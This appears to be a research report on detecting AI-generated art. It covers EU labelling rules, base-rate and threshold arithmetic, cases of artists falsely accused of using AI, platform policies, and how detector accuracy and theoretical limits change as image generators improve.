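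Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI-generated content to be marked since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) attributes this grace period to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. The grace period ended three days before this report's cut-off of 5 December, so the effect on pictures in circulation is still unknown.

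Article 50 has separate duties for the companies that provide generators and for those who use them:

- **Providers** must mark the output in a form that software can read. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.
- **Deployers**, meaning organisations or people who use the systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Artistic, satirical and fictional works have a lighter regime.

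EU rules probably don't require a visible label on a picture of a dragon in an imaginary landscape, because nobody would mistake it for a real scene, but the generator's provider still has to mark the file. The headline of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) could give the impression that every synthetic picture now needs a visible label. The Commission's code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and includes an optional icon for visible labels.

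The law should make a positive check more common for new pictures, but it doesn't add marks to the millions generated earlier, and it can't stop someone from taking a screenshot.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Without a record, the decision depends on weaker evidence, and the base rate matters a lot. Suppose a competition receives 10,000 entries, 500 of them synthetic. An expert with the error rates from the Chicago study would flag about 427 of the synthetic works and 1,974 of the 9,500 human ones. Only 427 of the 2,401 flags, or 18%, would be correct.

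A detector that catches 97% of synthetic works and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag 485 synthetic works and 95 human ones, so 84% of its flags would be right. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the share of synthetic pictures that the judge catches, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. The next table applies the formula to other collections.

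| Share of entries that are synthetic | Expert's flags that are right | Detector's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 49% |
| 5% | 18% | 84% |
| 20% | 51% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% |

If the synthetic entries came from a newer generator and the detector missed 43% of them, as the CLIP detector did with Stable Diffusion 3.5, it would catch about 284 and miss about 216. The share of correct flags would still fall only from 84% to 75%.

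An organiser usually doesn't know the base rate, but can estimate it from the share of entries that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags 580 of the 10,000 entries, the estimated base rate is (0.058 − 0.01) / (0.97 − 0.01) = 5%. This works only if both error rates are accurate for these entries. If the detector's false positive rate on them were 3%, the same 580 flags would give an estimate of about 3%.

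Reported pictures probably have a higher base rate of synthetic images than random entries do. But if someone reported a picture because of a strange hand, and the organiser has already raised the base rate for that reason, the hand should not count again as separate evidence.

### What a spotless test result allows

A detector with no false positives in testing can still accuse many artists. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of making no mistakes on n human works is:

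chance of no mistakes = (1 − f)^n

The Chicago collection contained 280 human works. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human works in the long run would have a 6% chance of flagging none of them. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, about 1.1% for 280 works. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of 9,500 human entries.

The limit is approximately 3 / n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 human works similar to those it will check and get no false positives.

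### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

How certain an organiser should be depends on what happens next. If a false accusation does harm A and a missed synthetic work does harm M, acting against the artist does less expected harm only when:

chance that the picture is synthetic > A / (A + M)

If wrongly disqualifying an artist is 20 times as bad as missing a synthetic entry, disqualification is justified only when the chance that the entry is synthetic exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Entries flagged by the detector have an average chance of 84%, which isn't enough. Privately asking for working files does much less harm. If asking an artist whose entry isn't synthetic is half as bad as missing a synthetic one, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33%, so the same flag is enough to justify the request.

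The same reasoning can set the detector's threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector in the first section had a false positive rate of 5% and missed 20% of synthetic works. At 0.8, those rates were 1% and 35%. On these 10,000 entries, the higher threshold would reduce false positives from 475 to 95 and increase missed synthetic works from 100 to 175. That is 380 fewer false accusations and 75 more misses, so the lower threshold would be better only if one miss were more than five times as bad as one false accusation.

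If half the entries were synthetic, the higher threshold would spare only 200 artists a false accusation and would miss 750 more synthetic entries. The lower threshold would be better unless a false accusation were at least 3.75 times as bad as a miss. So a threshold that suits a website full of AI-generated pictures can be wrong for a small illustration prize, even if the detector's error rates are the same.

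### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the picture is synthetic only if the detector is calibrated, so that about nine out of ten pictures with that score are synthetic. The formula that produces the score keeps it between 0 and 1 but doesn't guarantee calibration, so someone has to check by counting how many pictures with a given score are synthetic.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half synthetic, a score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that a picture is synthetic. In the competition, the odds before looking at any picture are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19, instead of 1 to 1. The odds after a score of 0.9 are therefore 9 × 1/19 = 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

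A better way to use a score is to compare how often synthetic and human works receive one like it. The builder runs the detector on labelled art that was not in its training data and calculates:

likelihood ratio = share of synthetic works with such a score / share of human works with such a score

If 8% of synthetic works and 0.5% of human works score between 0.85 and 0.95, the likelihood ratio for a score in that range is 16. Multiplying the competition's odds of 1 to 19 by 16 gives odds of 16 to 19, or a probability of 46%. Estimating the ratio reliably requires many human works, because in a test set of 200 human works, the 0.5% would be a single picture.

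These percentages apply only to art like that in the test collection. A commercial service that reports "90% AI" for an ink drawing may never have measured how often ink drawings made by humans get the same score.

### When two detectors agree

A second flag from a similar detector adds less evidence than it appears to. Suppose two detectors each catch 97% of synthetic works and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag about 470 of the 500 synthetic entries but only one of the 9,500 human ones, and 99.8% of the works flagged by both would be synthetic.

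Now suppose the two detectors were trained on the same pictures and both tend to mistake polished digital paintings for AI-generated art. If the second detector also flags 60% of the 95 human works that the first one flagged, 57 artists have work wrongly flagged by both. With the same 470 synthetic works, 89% of the works flagged by both are synthetic, only slightly better than the 84% from one detector.

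Detectors can make the same mistakes because they use the same training collection, pretrained network or shortcut. An embedding detector is better paired with a reconstruction detector than with another embedding detector, which fits Pandey's results on photographs. Running both detectors on the same human works directly tests whether their mistakes overlap. Two independent detectors with false positive rates of 1% would both flag about one human work in 10,000, so even five joint mistakes in 1,000 works would show strong dependence.

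People can also make the same errors as a detector, such as taking very polished human work for AI art. An expert who has already seen the detector's score is even less independent of it.

### Artists accused of using AI

In several public cases, accusers have dismissed evidence from the artist. In December 2022, moderators of the Reddit forum r/Art banned the digital artist Ben Moran over *A Muse in Warzone*, an illustration of a character from a fantasy series. Moran offered them the layered Photoshop file. A moderator replied that the picture was "so obviously an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter" whether Moran had painted it, Vice reported. The moderator also told Moran to "find a different style", according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*. No working file could have helped Moran, because the forum was enforcing its ban on AI art based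 on how the picture looked.

The artist David Revoy publishes sped-up recordings of the drawing process, but commenters still call the pictures AI-generated. *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of such comments from several platforms. Revoy has posted art online for more than 20 years and says that developers trained generators on it without consent. If so, the pictures may resemble AI-generated art partly because generators imitate artists like Revoy.

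Accusations can also affect people who didn't publish the work. In *Not Everything is AI Art* (October 2026), the musician and video-maker Jordan described comments attacking comic art by a hired illustrator. Jordan showed the stages of the work but withheld the illustrator's full name to protect the illustrator's reputation. Jordan also admitted that a couple of licensed AI images had ended up in videos unnoticed. Those images gave some basis for general suspicion of the channel, but they didn't make the accusation against the comic art correct.

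Disabled artists may face a higher risk, because people treat unusual errors as signs of AI. A blind artist's petition, *Protect Disabled Artists From False AI Accusations*, describes a lost commission and bans from several platforms, and says the supposed errors came from the artist's blindness. This is one person's unverified account, but it fits the Chicago experts' tendency to mistake human flaws for signs of AI.

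Some accusations remain unresolved. Fans suspected AI in artwork for a Kingdom Hearts game collection because Donald Duck had four fingers on one hand and five on the other. Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix denies claims its Kingdom Hearts Collection artwork was AI-generated* reports that the publisher attributed the error to an artist. A corrected version later appeared online. Neither the extra finger nor the correction shows which side is right. Dated layers from the original file would be more useful evidence.

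Photographers have had similar problems. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that a contest disqualified a genuine phone photograph after judges found it "a little AI-ish". It also summarises a May 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which one detector flagged 40% of authentic news photographs as AI-generated. PhotoWorkout's main complaint is that the accused usually have no way to appeal. An organiser can fix this by telling the artist what the evidence is and having someone else review the reply.

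### What working files and live drawing can prove

Working files are the best evidence most artists can offer, but they vary in strength. A layered file with rough sketches, abandoned ideas and hundreds of separate strokes is hard to fake, while a file with one finished layer shows almost nothing. A recording shows how the picture on the screen was made, but not whether the artist was copying an AI-generated picture just outside the frame. This is a real possibility, since TechRadar has reported on professionals who remake AI-generated designs by hand.

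The artist whose complaint Willison reposted asked accusers to compare the picture with the artist's portfolio first. The comparison is quick and doesn't need the artist's cooperation. A style that has developed gradually since before 2022 supports the artist, although it can't show how the artist made one recent picture.

In Chinese communities for commissioned anime-style art, people have started settling disputes over AI use through live drawing contests called AI duidu. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in these contests for *But Can You Draw It Live?* The accuser sets a new subject, the artist draws it on a livestream, and community members vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Both sides often leave money with an intermediary, who pays the winner. The stake can be two or three times the price of the commission.

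A livestream tests whether an artist has the necessary skill, but Shen and colleagues stress that it can't prove how the artist made an earlier picture. A skilled painter who used a generator to save time could pass, while an honest artist who works slowly or panics on camera could fail.

The interviewees reported ten wins for the accuser, eight cancelled contests and two still in progress, but no wins for the accused. Some interviewees may have described the same contest, and only three of the 17 were accused artists, so we can't tell from these numbers how often honest artists lose. One of those three reported cyberbullying to the police after a cancelled contest. Community members disagreed about whether tracing an AI image or using one for ideas counted as AI use, so voters could agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts.

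Asking for files works better if the rules require entrants to keep them. Suppose 10% of people who enter synthetic works can produce convincing files (an invented figure). If a detector's flag is right 84% of the time, the odds that a flagged picture is synthetic are about 5.1 to 1.

| Situation | Human artists who can produce files | Chance of a synthetic work if files are convincing | Chance of a synthetic work if files are missing |
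|---|---|---|---|
| No advance notice | 50% | 51% | 90% |
| Rule announced in advance | 95% | 35% | 99% |

If the organiser gave no notice of the rule, missing files multiply the odds by 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, because many honest artists flatten or delete their layers. With notice, the factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If disqualification requires 95% certainty, missing files are enough only when the organiser announced the rule. Convincing files should end the case with or without notice. For physical paintings, the organiser could instead ask for sketches, photographs of unfinished stages or an inspection of the canvas.

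### Current platform and competition rules

ArtStation, a portfolio site that many video game artists use, allows AI-generated art but now relies on labels and filters to separate it from other work. KitBash bought the site from Epic Games in August 2026. In September, KitBash turned on a "NoAI" tag for all new and existing projects and began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers. The tag is an instruction to AI companies not to train on a project and is not evidence that a person made the picture. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that ArtStation also admitted that its labels and filters had not stopped synthetic pictures from crowding out other art.

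New rules followed on 9 November, according to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* Artists must declare each work as primarily generative AI, mixed, or entirely non-generative. Users can report undeclared AI art, and by default the site hides projects declared as AI-generated. Viewers can also choose how readily it hides work that other people have reported:

- "Strict" hides a work after just a few reports.
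- "Balanced" requires a moderate level of reports.
- "Loose" hides a work only when the signals from users are strongest.

The reports come from people judging by eye, who often mistake human work for AI. If the filter counts reports without adjusting for the number of viewers, it puts popular artists at a disadvantage. A human work with 100,000 viewers would get 100 reports if only one viewer in 1,000 reported it. ArtStation would protect artists better if it treated reports as a reason to request files and let artists appeal.

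ArtStation argues that most users declare AI use honestly and that better discovery tools can keep professional work visible, but many artists want the site to remove all AI-generated work. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, noted that some saw an easier solution than the September measures. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, summarised most reactions as between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because AI companies had had years to collect the art.

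Other marketplaces also depend on declarations. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require Adobe Stock contributors to label generated work and to have the necessary rights. Cubebrush, which sells digital art resources, wants an AI-free marketplace but still accepts AI products. It hides products labelled as AI from everyone without a direct link, and deletes AI products that sellers have labelled as AI-free. Sellers who label their AI products honestly therefore lose nearly all visibility, which gives dishonest sellers a reason to risk deletion.

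San Diego Comic-Con's art show has a stricter rule, banning material created "either partially or wholly" by AI. The show adopted it after artists objected to a more permissive policy. The concept artist Tiana Oreglia told 404 Media that accepting AI work was a slippery slope towards normalising it, and that an institution built on artists' work should stand firm. The ban is difficult to enforce with a detector, because detectors often miss small generated areas. Layered files are more useful, since they can show where each part of the picture came from.

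## Estimating how long detection will work as generators improve

A detector that nobody updates can fail as soon as a new generator comes out. Detectors retrained on recent pictures still do well on most generators from 2025 and 2026. No measurement so far supports a date by which detection will stop working. Detection has a theoretical limit, but synthetic pictures would have to match human-made ones much more closely than they seem to now before detection became hopeless. Nearly all the evidence comes from photographs and general images.

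### Accuracy by release date

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, tested their detector, FOX, and four earlier ones on 33 generators. They trained all five detectors on the same pictures, none of which came from those generators. The table shows each detector's average AUC. The overall average includes the newest generators, so the average for the 19 older ones, calculated from the results for each generator, gives a fairer comparison.

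| Detector | All 33 generators | 19 older generators | 14 released after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.959 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the newest generators. The fifth, SPAI, which looks for unusual spectra, did about as well on the newest generators as on older ones, but it was the weakest of the five on every group.

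One generator, FLUX.2 Klein, accounts for about two-thirds of FOX's drop. FOX's AUC on it was 0.536, barely better than guessing, and without it FOX's average on the newest group would be 0.965. DINO-MAC's decline is broader, since its average without FLUX.2 Klein would still be only 0.890. Release date is also a poor guide to how detectable an individual generator is. FOX had an AUC of 0.993 on the recent Seedream 5.0 but 0.900 on the much older Firefly.

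The real images in this test came from five collections of photographs, so the results don't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag a painter's work.

### Newer generators and better generators

A detector can fail on a new generator because the generator leaves unfamiliar traces or because its pictures are closer to human-made ones. Retraining can fix the first problem, but it can help with the second only if some differences remain.

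FOX seems to have failed on FLUX.2 Klein's pictures mainly because the generator was unfamiliar. DE-FAKE, the 2022 detector that barely worked on art in the Chicago study, had an AUC of 0.865 on the same pictures. They must therefore still differ measurably from the photographs, though the difference could be in subject or file history rather than in traces of generation.

FOX's training provides some evidence that newer generators are also harder to detect. About 98% of its synthetic training pictures came from the fairly recent Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet FOX was nearly perfect on Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why it did better on old generators than on new ones. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose the version of FOX that did best on Chameleon, a collection published in 2024. That choice may have favoured traces left by older generators.

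*Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper decline by release year. PLM, one of the detectors it tested, scrambles a picture's content so that the classifier has to rely on pixel-level traces. After training on pictures from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, PLM caught 96% to 99% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Midjourney 6, Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, all released by 2024. It caught 0.3% or less from four 2025 generators (Midjourney 7, Seedream 3.0, Imagen 4 and Nano Banana Pro).

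The full results don't support a simple trend. The table shows the share of AI-generated pictures that PLM detected in Treasure (the team's collection from 64 generators) and in the older AIGIBench.

| Generator | Treasure | AIGIBench |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | 99.0% | Not included |
| Nano Banana (2025) | 98.6% | Not included |
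| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 0.0% | Not included |

PLM detected nearly all the FLUX.1-dev pictures in one collection and almost none in the other, so the generator's age can't explain the difference. The pictures in the two collections came from different places, and a difference in compression or resizing most likely explains the gap. Compression or resizing could also explain some of the 2025 failures.

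A fair test comparing generators by release date would give them all the same prompts and process all the files identically. It would then retrain the detector on many pictures from the new generator. If accuracy recovered, the detector had failed only because the generator was unfamiliar. If accuracy stayed low, that would be evidence that the generator's pictures had become more like human ones.

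### The theoretical limit

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different two groups of pictures are. Imagine every possible rule for deciding which pictures to flag. TV is the largest gap that any rule can achieve between the share of synthetic pictures it flags and the share of human-made ones:

TV = largest possible value of (share of synthetic pictures flagged − share of human-made pictures flagged)

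If pictures came in only three kinds, they might make up 50%, 30% and 20% of human art and 20%, 30% and 50% of synthetic art. The best rule would then flag the third kind as synthetic, and the total variation distance (TV) would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. TV is 0 when the two groups are statistically identical and 1 when they have no pictures in common.

It follows that no detector can catch a larger share of synthetic pictures than its false positive rate plus TV. AUC is the area under the curve of the share caught plotted against the false positive rate, so calculating the area under this ceiling gives:

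AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Balanced accuracy can be at most (1 + TV) / 2.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Most synthetic pictures caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 60% | 21% |

The last column matters most for accusations against artists. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, but catching 90% of synthetic pictures with a 1% false positive rate requires at least 0.89. As generators improve, detectors could therefore become too unreliable to use for accusing individuals long before their AUC becomes poor.

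Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved the AUC bound in a paper on text, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but their proof holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to pictures. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that the overlap between two sources limits every classifier, but that changing the evidence changes the limit. For pictures, this means that an original file may allow better detection than a screenshot. Applying the same compression to both groups cannot increase TV. A watermark raises TV by adding a difference between them, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out for text.

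The evidence that total variation distance (TV) is shrinking is harder to apply to images. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate human text more closely, and they tested this in two small experiments, neither of which involved images. In one, larger networks learned artificial three-token sequences more accurately. In the other, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, after merging the whole vocabulary into five groups so that they could estimate TV. The estimates fell as the models grew, but merging words can hide differences, so a lower estimate doesn't prove that the true distance fell.

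TV also depends on which human works are compared. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a novelist and a schoolchild write differently, and the same is true of art. A generator's anime pictures may be very far from Renaissance paintings but very close to current anime, so a single TV for "human art" would be misleading.

### Judging many works together

Even if single pictures become hard to judge, an artist's whole portfolio may still provide enough evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made this reply to the work on the AUC bound. They showed that for n independent works from the same source:

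TV(n) ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−n × TV² / 2)

The proof is based on counting how many works in a portfolio are flagged as synthetic. Suppose the best rule flags 40% of human works and 60% of synthetic ones, so TV is 0.2. In a portfolio of 200 works, it would flag about 80 if they were human-made and about 120 if they were synthetic. With a cut-off of 100 flags, the chance of misclassifying the portfolio is at most exp(−4), or 1.8%, in either case. TV(200) is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.018 = 0.96, and the best possible balanced accuracy rises from 60% on one work to at least 98% on the portfolio. With fewer than 35 works, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

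The assumption of independence is weak because an artist's works share a style, medium, scanner and software, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the rest. Suppose the 40% false positive rate is the average for two equally large groups of artists, 20% for painters and 60% for polished digital illustrators. An illustrator's 200 genuine works would then produce about 120 flags, as many as a synthetic portfolio of the same size, and adding more works would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

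Chakraborty and colleagues also give a weaker bound for dependent samples:

TV(n) ≥ 1 − 4 × exp(−2 × (n × TV / 2 − D)² / n)

Here D is (group size − 1) × ρ, summed over all groups of related works, where ρ measures how strongly each work follows the earlier ones in its group. For 200 works in 20 series of ten, with a TV of 0.2, the bound guarantees about 0.93 if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.05, D is 9 and the bound is negative, so detection might still work but is no longer guaranteed.

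The portfolio method also assumes that all the works have the same origin. It could help expose an account that posts only synthetic pictures, but not an illustrator who used a generator for one commission. Before using it, a builder should measure false positive rates on whole portfolios by artists not in the training data.

### Will generators close the gap?

The best reason to expect detection to last is that a picture can look human-made without statistically matching pictures made by humans. US adults correctly identified only 54% of images from generators released since 2025, while FOX's average AUC on the newest generators in its tests was 0.934. The two tests used different images, but the gap suggests that much of the evidence is invisible to people. Developers mainly want attractive pictures that follow the prompt, so they may have little reason to fix faint errors in texture that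 don't affect either goal.

The measured AUCs also show that TV is still fairly large. Rearranging the AUC bound gives:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

FOX's AUC of 0.907 on GPT-Image-2 implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.57. Differences in subject and file history contribute to this figure along with traces of generation, so the distance between carefully matched pictures could be smaller.

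Chakraborty and colleagues add that human writing is so varied that it would be hard for a model to match all of it. Human art is varied too, but this doesn't protect every artist from false positives. Suppose a generator could perfectly reproduce a tenth of human art and none of the rest. TV would be 0.9, and the best possible balanced accuracy would be 95%, achieved by flagging every picture in the styles the generator can imitate. The overall false positive rate would be 10%, but every human picture in those styles would be wrongly flagged. Illustrators in popular digital styles probably face the greatest risk, because generators produce so many pictures like theirs.

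Developers could also remove the traces by running a detector during training and penalising the generator whenever the detector identifies its pictures as generated, much as a GAN uses its discriminator. This can leave traces that the detector doesn't measure, and retraining a detector on deliberately difficult pictures, as PROBE does, can help it find them. A developer who trained against many kinds of detector at once would be harder to counter.

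Commercial developers have reasons not to do this. They need to keep synthetic pictures out of their own training data, and EU law now requires them to mark their output. Neither reason applies to people who adapt open models at home, so pictures from adapted models may well be the hardest to detect.

As more artists use AI to enlarge pictures or fill in small areas, human-made files will contain more traces of neural networks. TV could then shrink even if generators stopped improving.

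On this evidence, regularly retrained detectors will probably still be useful for ranking original files by how likely they are to be AI-generated through the next few generations of image generators. A single score will likely stop being enough to justify an accusation much sooner, especially for styles that generators imitate well.

### Could attribution outlast detection?

Attribution could still work after the variety of human art has made detection unreliable, because it only needs traces that differ from one generator to another, even if human art contains similar ones.

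It can't survive if generators match human art completely. Total variation distances obey this rule:

TV(A, B) ≤ TV(A, human) + TV(B, human)

If the outputs of generators A and B were each at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the same body of human art, they would be at most 0.1 from each other. The best classifier would then identify the right generator at most 55% of the time. Attribution can keep working after detection fails only while each generator's output still has distinctive features, such as a narrow range of textures.

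Attribution wouldn't replace detection even then, because a closed-set classifier also assigns human paintings to a generator. Attribution is more likely to remain useful when someone has already admitted using AI and the dispute is about which model they used.

### Keeping a detector up to date

Of the 64 generators in Treasure, 29 date from 2025, which is more than two a month. A website that screens art should therefore probably check for new releases monthly and collect pictures, in the styles its users post, from each generator they are likely to try. It also needs new human works, since artists' tools and styles change too.

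A few pictures from a new generator can be enough for a first update to a detector. Wang and colleagues' detector, Fleet, uses ten, along with human-made examples and 1,000 stored training pictures that help it retain what it has learned. An update takes about 30 minutes on eight graphics processors. Updating Fleet with ten pictures from Seedream 4.0 raised the share of that generator's pictures it caught from 20.4% to 73.1%.

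Small updates don't always work well enough. Updated with ten examples, Fleet caught only 52.0% of Midjourney 7 pictures. It caught 80.1% of Nano Banana Pro pictures but also wrongly flagged 21% of the images that weren't AI-generated. That false positive rate is too high for an art site, so each update needs a new test on human art before use.

Updating a detector for one generator can also make it less accurate on earlier ones. Fleet largely avoided this. After five updates, its accuracy on the original validation pictures had fallen only from 99.98% to 99.78%, and its accuracy on earlier generators had mostly held or improved. A longer sequence of 20 generators gave similar results. Cutting the number of stored pictures from 1,000 to 200 made the updates less effective, lowering accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

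The test pictures need to come from outside the training collection. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose a version of FOX using pictures like those in its training data, its AUC on five unfamiliar generators was 0.950. Choosing with the independent Chameleon collection raised this to 0.997. The AUC on the training collection's validation pictures was 0.999 both times, so it did not reflect the difference. A builder should choose versions using one outside collection and keep another, with pictures from the newest generators, for the final test.

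Every test result should include the date, the detector version, the generator versions and the kinds of human art in the test. Results for each generator should stay separate, because an average can hide a failure like the one on FLUX.2 Klein. The builder should also check the threshold each time. FOX's AUC on Firefly was 0.900, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 58.7%.

Attribution lists also need updating, but the updates can take less training. Livne and colleagues took a network trained on OpenFake, refitted only its last layer for DRAGON's 25 generators, and got 96.6% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for a network trained fully on DRAGON. Refitting a DRAGON-trained network for OpenFake gave 86.8%, compared with 95.0% for full training on OpenFake. Starting with a broad mix of generators and settings therefore seems to make later updates easier.

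A builder should decide in advance when to retire a detector. One reasonable rule is to withdraw it if its false positive rate on new human art exceeds the agreed limit, or if it misses too many pictures from a widely used generator and retraining doesn't help. An outdated detector is risky even if it never flags human art, because it gives new synthetic pictures low scores that people may take as proof of human work. Until a replacement is ready, the website should show the date of the last test and the generators it covered, and return "not tested" instead of "human-made" for pictures that may come from newer generators.
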